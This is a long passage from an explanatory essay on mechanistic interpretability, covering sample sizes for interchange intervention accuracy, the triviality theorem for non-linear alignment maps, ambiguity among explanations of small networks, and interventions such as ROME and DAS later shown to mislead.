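For a margin of 0.02 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²) = 3.689/0.0008, which rounds up to 4,612 tests. Halving the margin to 0.01 would take four times as many. The number of possible tests doesn't appear in the formula, so 4,612 random pairs would be enough both for the addition network, with its million pairs of inputs, and for a language model with vastly more.

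For the hypothetical chatbot with an IIA of 92% over 1,000 interventions, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so the true IIA could be from 87.7% to 96.3%. By this calculation, a researcher could not yet claim that it is above 90%.

Researchers also need more tests if they choose the best of many scores, because the best score may be high by luck. Pîslar and colleagues scored seven high-level models at 12 layers, 84 scores in all. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the scores, which raises the number of tests needed for each from 4,612 to 10,150 at a margin of 0.02.

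### Checking the results while the test is running

The formula assumes that nobody checks the results early and stops if they are favourable. But a researcher may check after 100 interventions and again after 500, stopping once the score is above 90%. Each check is another chance for the score to pass 90% by luck, so the probability of a wrong conclusion rises above 5%.

Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true score. The simplest version gives the nth interval an error allowance of 6δ/(π²n²). These allowances shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to δ, so researchers can check the score as often as they like and stop at any point. However, the intervals are wider. After 4,612 tests, the margin is about 0.048 instead of 0.02, and reaching 0.02 takes about 31,100 tests.

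A second version needs far fewer tests when the results vary little. For each possible value of the true score, the computer simulates a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the results will average something else. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The computer rules out every value whose gambler reaches $20. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

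Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that they suspect will fail. If they draw one kind twice as often as the stated distribution requires, they count each of those results half as much, so the average remains correct. In Asiaee's comparison, this approach took more tests than ordinary random sampling. Establishing that a fairly accurate model was above 90% typically took 3,800 tests with sampling that learned from earlier failures and 1,217 with random sampling. Showing that a poor model was below 70% took 118 tests with the first method and 88 with the second.

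### How the choice of interventions changes the verdict

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The network has 512 neurons in its second hidden layer, and the proposed high-level models are smaller networks that keep 256 units there. Each test takes two images and, with a fixed probability, replaces each unit's activation in the small network on one image with its activation on the other. It then makes the corresponding change in the full network and checks whether the two networks still output the same digit.

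| How the smaller network was made | Agreement when each unit has a 50% chance of a swap | Agreement when each unit has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons whose activations vary most | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| Merge neurons with similar roles | 55.9% | 98.4% |
| Keep neurons at random | 52.1% | 95.4% |

When each activation had a 50% chance of being changed, no small network came near the 90% that Asiaee required. With a 10% chance, all three in the table passed, and the best needed only 64 tests. Both results are correct because the two tests measure different things. The milder test is probably also easier to pass because, when few activations change, both networks will often still output the original digit, as they would without any intervention. Even the network made from randomly chosen neurons passed, so a score above 90% on this test is weak evidence that researchers have identified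 the important neurons.

The score also depended on how agreement was measured. In one comparison with a 50% chance of a swap, it was 67.4% when Asiaee counted matching answers and 57.8% when he compared the probabilities behind them. The two intervals did not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. When the chance of a swap was 20% or less, the two measures gave similar results.

Asiaee's second experiment used GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified a circuit, a group of attention heads that they believed produced this behavior. Asiaee ran GPT-2 on a corrupted prompt, restored the proposed heads' activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the preference for "Mary" came back. All 13 heads together restored 97.2%, and it took 102 tests to establish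 that the true figure was at least 90%. But three of the heads restored 96.4% and passed the same threshold after 110 tests. These tests reliably estimate how much each group restores, but both groups pass, so the tests can't settle which one is the mechanism. Asiaee accepts this limit, writing that the method estimates a score and does not address whether the chosen abstraction captures the right causal structure.

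### Rare errors

A high average can hide rare failures. Suppose a high-level model is wrong in 1% of cases. The probability that n random tests all miss the problem is 0.99ⁿ, so for a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure, n has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If a causal model is wrong in 1% of cases, a researcher needs 299 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it is wrong in one case out of 10,000, the number rises to 29,956. When 299 random tests produce no failures, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

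These figures apply only to cases that could be sampled. If 1% of the chatbot's tests involve a common misconception that exposes the difference between "truthful" and "confident", 299 tests will probably include at least one. The researcher doesn't have to suspect misconceptions in particular, but the collection has to be broad enough to include them, or no number of tests will expose the difference.

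### Combining causal models

An IIA of 78% could mean that a causal model fails occasionally on every kind of input, or that it works perfectly on most kinds and fails on one. In the second case, researchers may be able to repair the model. Pîslar and colleagues do this with a combined causal model, in which the input determines which variables are active. For example, a combined model of addition could start by adding the first two numbers if x is at most 3, start with the last two if x is 4 to 6, and add all three at once if x is larger.

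A computer decides which inputs go with which model. For each candidate model, it takes every pair of inputs, swaps in both directions and records how many of the two results match the model's prediction. It then finds the largest group of inputs on which some candidate's average match rate is above a chosen threshold, assigns the group to that candidate and repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. That model always passes but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial one.

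They tried this on GPT-2 small after training it on 64 logical expressions of the kind "not (X and not Y)". When they required perfect agreement, no single model they compared covered more than about half of the expressions. One combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When they required only 80% agreement, each single model covered all the expressions, so combining them did not increase coverage.

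The higher coverage is partly a result of the procedure, because the computer chooses the groups using the same swaps it then scores them on. Someone also has to find out what the inputs in a group have in common, because a list of 48 expressions on which a model works doesn't explain why it fails on the other 16.

### Splitting inputs by where a model holds

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address this second problem. They first discard the inputs that the network gets wrong, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the explanation. Next they find a location for the variable, for instance with DAS. They then connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted result, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If it succeeds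 on inputs that weren't used to form the groups, the split is unlikely to be an accident of the sample.

One of their tests used a GPT-2 small model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. They deliberately began with a high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found an early location where this variable had an IIA of about 78%. The splitting procedure then separated the inputs almost perfectly by whether "A and B" was true.

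The split makes sense if the location holds only C. A swap would copy C from the source and leave "A and B" as it was in the base. The output would match the prediction whenever C is true in the source, which happens half the time. When C is false, the output would match only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens in 10 cases out of 16. The expected IIA is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 10/16, or about 81%, close to the observed 78%. If both inputs come from the same group, "A and B" has the same value in both, so every swap succeeds.

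Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" to the high-level model as a separate variable, repeated the procedure on it and found that it splits further into A and B. This also showed that the network does not use the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)". They had started with only the final answer and used the pattern of failures to find the missing variables. This weakens Reber's third step, the claim that researchers learn nothing about hypotheses outside the space they chose. But they already knew the formula, which makes it easier to recognize "A and B" as the difference between two groups.

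They also studied a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked about one of them. According to the high-level model, it finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs behaved as predicted. The good group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness in the middle of the list by examining the scores at each position, while here it appeared in the pattern of successful swaps. New inputs selected by a simple rule based on position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier that used the network's internal features had an IIA of 98%.

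A high score within a group can be misleading, though. In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for the variable "language" in Llama-3.1-8B when it recalls facts about cities. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a location that had no effect on language would also pass. The informative swaps are between languages, and most of them failed, so Li and colleagues concluded that the location does not represent language in general.

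They also acknowledge that someone must specify a task and a candidate model before applying their method, and that they tested it mostly on models with a single variable.

### What people still choose

Even with the variables and the map fixed, these procedures leave several choices to people:

- **The score.** The same digit network agreed with its smaller version 67.4% of the time by one measure and 57.8% by another.
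- **The distribution of inputs.** A collection without common misconceptions can't separate "truthful" from "confident".
- **The distribution of interventions.** Three small digit networks passed when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap and failed when it had a 50% chance.
- **The threshold.** Single models of the logic task covered every expression at 80% agreement and about half of them or fewer at 100%.

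Making these choices in advance is different from judging the result by expectation. A researcher who requires an IIA of 90% has decided how much error to tolerate, and the network's outputs then determine whether the causal model meets the requirement. The result can go against what the researchers expected. Redwood Research also used causal scrubbing on a popular account of induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" predicts B the next time it sees A. The simple version recovered only 35% of the loss. Redwood raised this to 86% by adding pathways, but a co-author later wrote that the method's negative results had led the team to abandon interpretability research within months.

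Researchers' expectations can still influence the outcome if they choose the intervention distribution after seeing the results. Someone who tries both swap rates on the digit network and reports only the milder one can make a favoured model pass. Asiaee's intervals don't prevent this, since each is valid for its own distribution, so he recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak interventions to strong ones. Publishing the choice of distributions before running the tests would also help prevent it.

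Expectations also influence the test's design, because researchers choose the inputs and interventions they think matter. But anyone who repeats the test with a 10% chance of a swap should get about 99% for the best of the small digit networks, whether or not they think 10% was sensible. If they think it was too mild, they can run the test at 50% and see the same network fail.

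## Why one network fits many causal models

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% shows that a high-level model agrees with the network under a particular abstraction map, but other models may fit the network too. If researchers allow maps of any complexity, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can score 100% on almost any network. Even with simple maps, small networks often fit several algorithms perfectly.

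### The triviality theorem

In distributed alignment search (DAS), the alignment map is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function, however irregular. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, for all interchange interventions, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
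2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same output on every ordinary run.

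These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, language models with the usual transformer design almost certainly meet the second condition before training. The third can fail because some language models have tokens that they can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In a layer that has to hold a variable, it gives each possible hidden state a new list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the whole hidden state. There are always enough numbers to do this because the possible hidden states are countable, while the real numbers are not. Each hidden state also identifies the input, so a look-up table can convert the variable's number into the value the algorithm gives that variable.

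A swap then puts a number from one input's code into another's. The mixed code usually belongs to no input, so Sutter and colleagues can choose which hidden state it stands for. They choose one from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's predicted answer. The third condition ensures there are enough such states to give every mixed code a different one, which keeps the map invertible.

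### A look-up map for addition

A small made-up network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and has a layer with two neurons. The first neuron holds the three digits side by side, and the second holds their total, so the input [1, 3, 5] gives (135, 9). The rest of the network outputs the second neuron's value. The addition is finished by this layer, and nothing later uses S1, the sum of the first two numbers.

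We can still make S1 appear there. The map can turn (135, 9) into the code (135, 135), and do the same for every other input. The first number in the code stands for S1 and the second for everything else. A table gives S1 = 4 for 135 and S1 = 9 for 456.

Now we swap S1 from [4, 5, 6] into [1, 3, 5], which gives the code (456, 135). No input has this code. The high-level model predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so we define the map to turn (456, 135) back into the hidden state (1456135, 14). The 14 makes the network output 14, and the long number only keeps this hidden state different from all the others. If we fill in the 999,000 entries for pairs of different inputs the same way, the IIA is 100%.

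The rival model, which adds the last two numbers first, predicts 12 for this swap. To make it score 100% as well, we change the entry to (1456135, 12) and adjust the other entries to match. The interchange intervention that could tell the two models apart now supports whichever one we choose. The network supplies only a different label for each input and a way to output any total, while the table contains the rest of the arithmetic.

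### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps from data. They compared three kinds: leaving the neurons as they are, rotating them as in DAS, and passing them through a second, reversible neural network.

They began with the task of comparing two pairs of objects, on which Geiger, Wu and colleagues had first tried DAS. When the map was a rotation, the IIA of the causal model with one variable per pair fell sharply in the network's third layer, which suggests that the network holds these variables in its earlier layers. When the map was the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were held. The most complex map also scored over 80%, well above chance, on untrained networks with random weights.

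One high-level model, whose only variable was the identity of the first object, stayed near chance with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small, because further experiments indicated that the hidden states do contain the object's identity.

They also used Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The task was the same kind as in Asiaee's GPT-2 experiment, completing a sentence with the right name. Their high-level model had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million weights, learn this task. But with a complex map, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because an untrained model fails the fifth condition. The most likely explanation is that the map learned the task while researchers were fitting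 it.

As training progressed, simpler maps could score close to 100%. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored almost 100% throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

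### How complex a map may be

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss variables that the network stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, a high score is not evidence about the network. Between these extremes, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a map for a given gain in accuracy.

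Researchers disagree about whether networks store variables non-linearly. One study found that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, encode a symbol's position by the size of a vector instead of its direction when trained to repeat lists of symbols. Sutter and colleagues also cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat such arrangements as linear features with several dimensions. They write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model.

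Researchers who use probes have had the same argument, because a complex probe can memorize the answers it is supposed to read out of the activations. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how short a combined description of the probe and its errors can be. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

### Does a rock implement every computation?

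Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. According to an early theory, a physical object implements a computation if some mapping from the object's states to the computation's states preserves the order of its steps. Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 degrees, and a program runs through the states A, B, A, B. If we map 10.0 and 10.2 to A and 10.1 and 10.3 to B, then by this theory the rock has run the program. Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument against naive theories of implementation in 1988, as did John Searle in 1992.

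David Chalmers replied that the mapping has to preserve more than one sequence of states. In his account, a computation's state has several components, and each must correspond to a part of the object. The parts must also influence one another as the components do, including from starting points that didn't occur. The mapping for the rock covers only what happened on one sunny day, not what the rock would have done with a different input, and it doesn't match components to parts of the rock.

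Causal abstraction has similar requirements, since it assigns variables to parts of the network and tests what happens when they change. The theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if the map is unrestricted. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, although Sutter and colleagues do not discuss the philosophical debate.

They accept the conclusion and argue that, in a minimal sense, the network does implement every such algorithm, because anyone who has the map can control the network's output in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation explains something. In the addition example, we can make the network output 14 by "setting S1 to 9", but we had to calculate 14 ourselves to write the table, so we learn nothing about how the network adds.

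This reply keeps the definition of implementation simple, but researchers must still decide which implementations are explanatory. A researcher who says that a network starts by adding the first two numbers usually also means that it doesn't start by adding the last two, and that claim requires a restriction on which maps are allowed.

### Many explanations of one small network

Allowing only simple maps would still leave more than one explanation in some cases. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks for every explanation that passes the usual tests. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine its value.

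Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Many formulas compute XOR, including "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". They counted 56 formulas that could fit in a network of this depth.

They searched in two ways:

- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two candidate formulas and tried every way of assigning the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with a perfect IIA, including some for each formula.
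- **Starting from a circuit.** They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the remaining networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR without error. There were 85. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activations in each circuit and found 535.8 complete interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

The maps label the activations of particular neurons as 0 or 1 without elaborate changes of coordinates, so a rule that permits only linear maps would not remove the ambiguity.

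The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that starts from algorithms and from 38 to 910,000 in the search that starts from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment with perfect IIA, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The counts for circuits are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

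Searching a large network exhaustively is impossible, so when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they searched only its last few layers. They found 3,209 working circuits there. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This extends the result for circuits to a somewhat larger network, though still far smaller than a language model.

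Some of these explanations may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network might well compute "A or B" twice, in which case both locations are correct. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions isn't enough to show where the network represents each variable. Researchers also need to match each variable with its own group of neurons. The XOR search did this and still found many possible matches.

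Two different formulas are harder to reconcile. Each may correctly predict the results of the interventions that its own map describes, so both can be useful. Méloux and colleagues mention this pragmatic view and compare it to physics, where two formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But the formulas conflict if someone claims that one of them is *the* algorithm the network uses.

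### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require writing down either interpretation.

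The test has three steps:

1. For each network, a computer makes variants by altering parts that don't matter for the task. The variants should share the original's interpretation.
2. It checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other.
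3. It repeats this n times and counts how often a network is closer to its own variant. With s as the count, the score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round contains two comparisons, one per network. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so s is about n and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

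Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they had written. Each network decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. With 100 networks for each algorithm, pairs that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

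Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two of the Pythia models were more similar to some GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

The score of 0.43 raises the question of whether the sorting networks have one explanation or four. At a coarse level, they all sort the list and then check it, but at a finer level, some sort upwards and others downwards. Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail, and that ignoring this level leads to absurd conclusions about which algorithms are equivalent. Some competing explanations of a network may therefore describe the same process at different levels of detail. This can't explain the XOR counts, though,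 because Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed.

The test avoids part of Reber's objection, because a computer compares the networks and nobody inspects or names a variable. But it shows only that two networks match. If researchers have misinterpreted a small Pythia model, a high score would lead them to misinterpret a large one in the same way. They also have to identify the unimportant parts beforehand, and the similarity measure assumes that linear differences between networks don't matter.

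### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest response to the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps. One reason to do so, which doesn't depend on whether the results look plausible, is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding them up. The next layer can therefore read any direction in a single step, but it would need more machinery to read a variable from a table with 999,000 entries. Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue that later parts of a system can probably use information easily if it is available linearly.

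Two other reasons to favour linear maps are weaker. Researchers have used linear maps to locate many variables, from sentiment to arithmetic, but most of these studies assumed linearity and so could not test it. The Pythia results seem to support linear maps, because the rotations' score rose as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot give a formal reason for it. In some cases, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had also partly learned the task.

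The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity is not enough. It describes a hypothetical language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added neuron records whether the subject is male (−1) or female (+1), but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

A rotation can make this neuron seem important. Suppose another direction controls the verb, and the model writes "is" when the value along that direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5), where the first number is gender and the second controls the verb. "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). The model writes "is" in both cases because the second number is negative.

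We now rotate by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is the sum of the two numbers divided by √2. When we copy this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's and rotate back, the result is (0, 0.5). The second number has become positive, so the model writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model contains no such rule. This happens because the new coordinate mixes the two numbers, so copying it lets a difference in the unused neuron change the number that determines the verb.

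Some other swaps would expose the mistake in this simplified case. If both sentences are about women, the swap changes nothing, so the model still writes "is", but the false rule predicts "are". Replacing the gender neuron alone would also have no effect. In a trained model, though, no one has labelled the unused directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found false features of this kind in real models, for both verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under interventions is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

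### Penalizing complexity

Researchers could allow complex maps but accept a more complex one only if it scores higher. The Pythia experiments suggest a way to check this without judging the explanation by eye, which is to compare a map's scores before and after the model is trained. On the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer map scores almost 100% both times, so its score doesn't show what the model learned. A rotation comes close to 100% only after training, and a computer can measure that difference, which comes from the model.

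The way networks learn also gives some reason to prefer simple algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that both people and neural networks favour solutions with short descriptions. If so, training is more likely to have produced a simple algorithm than a complex one, whichever researchers prefer.

Still, someone has to decide how much added accuracy justifies an extra layer in the map. In the XOR networks, choosing the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that researchers should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

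### Requiring a map to work on new inputs

The look-up map for addition would fail on [12, 3, 5] because it has no entry for 12. Sutter and colleagues found a similar failure in the name task. Their maps scored well on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when they fit the map on one set of names and tested it on another. Ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this, because the test sentences need to contain names that weren't used to fit the map.

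Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for requiring this kind of generalization because researchers rarely want to explain only the inputs they have already tested. If we think a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by comparing each pair separately, we expect the child to manage with arrows as well as faces. If the child fails, we were wrong about the method. Similarly, a language model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers should use the same variables for Canadian dollars and Turkish lira. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behave on such variations.

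This requirement has the best independent support of the three, because the network's behaviour on new inputs determines the result. An explanation can fail even if the researcher finds it convincing. People still choose which new inputs to try, and a map that works for new names may not work for another language. But anyone who doubts the explanation can test it on other inputs.

This requirement does not fully answer the theorem, which covers infinite lists of inputs, so a map that works on every possible sentence also exists for a false algorithm. The requirement helps because researchers have to learn the map from a limited sample, and they can't infer the missing entries of an arbitrary table. It might also fail to expose the false gender rule. The unused neuron records gender in new sentences too, so swaps between a man and a woman would still give the same misleading result.

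Apart from small amounts of noise, the XOR network has only four possible inputs, and all 159 assignments already work on them, so there is almost nothing left to generalize to. How easy an explanation is to say is not evidence about the network, though it might lead a researcher to prefer "(A or B) and not (A and B)." When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same width to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no clear further decline after that.

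## Interventions later found misleading, and what exposed them

The fourth step of Reber's argument is that only a person can tell what a variable means. He supports it with a list of interventions that researchers misread. Some edited a language model's knowledge, and others swapped its activations along a single direction. The initial results usually looked right to the researchers who ran the experiments. Other researchers found the problems by adding comparisons that the original experiments lacked.

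### Causal tracing and fact editing

Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model should continue with "Paris". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where such a model stores this kind of fact. They used causal tracing, which *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records its activations and the probability of "Paris".
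2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the tokens for "Eiffel Tower", and the probability falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher keeps the noise but puts back the clean activations at one token and one layer.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 80% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 45% in the restored run. Restoring the activations has then recovered 40 of the 75 lost percentage points. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where restoring the activations helps most. For facts, it helped most at the last token of the subject ("Tower") in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model stores facts in the MLPs of those layers, the parts that process each token separately.

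They then tried to confirm the location by editing it. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix W in one MLP:

W′ = W + abᵀ

ROME adds (b · x)a to the MLP's output for an activation x. It chooses the vectors a and b so that the model answers "Rome" when the subject is the Eiffel Tower and otherwise changes as little as possible. Meng and colleagues applied ROME at various layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and generalized best around the 18th layer, which agreed with the tracing. The researchers took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

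Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that many researchers treat a successful edit as confirmation of a location found by causal tracing. But a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the trace is stronger, that the component is necessary, or that no other component would do better. When they compared tracing results with editing success, tracing gave no useful guidance about which MLP layer to edit. Edits also worked in layers where tracing indicated that the fact was not stored.

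Both teams' results could be correct. Suppose half of all facts trace to layer 15 and half to layer 20, and editing works equally well at both layers for every fact. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects and editing success would both peak in the middle of the model. But knowing which layer a particular fact traces to would not help anyone choose where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues edited layers other than those causal tracing had identified and found that these edits could also succeed, so a successful edit doesn't confirm the tracing. Their result doesn't refute the tracing either, because a model may recall a fact in one layer and still accept a replacement in another. The original edits had matched expectations, so a researcher who checked them only against expectations would have found nothing wrong.

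### Edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the same kind of inference for truthfulness. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a probe on each head to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted those heads' activations by the average difference between the two kinds of answer. The model's answers became more truthful, which suggests that these heads encode truthfulness.

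Wang and Veitch first compared the selected heads with 16 random ones, repeating the draw 16 times. The selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), so the gap was almost certainly not due to chance, and the location seemed to have passed a strict control.

But the comparison put the random heads at a disadvantage. If a head's activations are similar for truthful and untruthful answers, the average difference between them is mostly noise, and shifting the activations by that difference is a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each group of heads to make truthful answers more probable relative to untruthful ones. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. It often worked just as well at the same random heads that had done badly before.

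They then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For 5 of them, the edit was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe. At that rate, editing any one of about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work as well, although 24 is a small sample. Such an edit shows that changing a head can make the model more truthful. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require much stronger evidence, namely that the model can't be truthful or untruthful without those heads.

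The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probability the model gives to fixed answers instead of by what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be related to what the model "knows", but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

Human judgement entered the experiment through the scoring. Two fine-tuned language models graded the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and somebody had to decide which answers in their training data were truthful. But the same models scored both groups of heads, and even if they measured truthfulness poorly, the selected heads had no clear advantage by that measure. The correction did not require anyone to inspect the heads' values.

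### A swap through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has one input, x, and three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The output always equals x, which reaches it through neuron h3. Neuron h1 also holds x, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is 0. Neuron h2 is dormant. It could change the output, but its activation is 0 for every input.

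Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so (h1, h2) is (1, 0) for the base and (5, 0) for the source. We replace the base's component along the diagonal, the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally, with the source's. The two components differ only because h1 differs, but the swap adds 2 to both h1 and h2, which gives (3, 2). Since h3 is still 1, the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The network returns the source's answer, as it would if we had replaced h3. But the swap used information from a neuron that can't affect the output to activate a neuron that is otherwise inactive. The false rule about gender and verbs in *Parasite Features* has the same geometry.

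Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. According to an earlier analysis, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS both in that MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

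The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues split the direction from DAS into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't, then repeated the swap with only the first part. For the residual stream, they defined the first part as whatever reaches the three main heads that copy the name.

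| What the swap replaced | Fall in the preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The model's preference is the logarithm of the odds between the two names. It averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 100% fall would make the names equally likely, but a 46.7% fall leaves about 1.9, or odds of 6 to 1, so the model still usually answers correctly.

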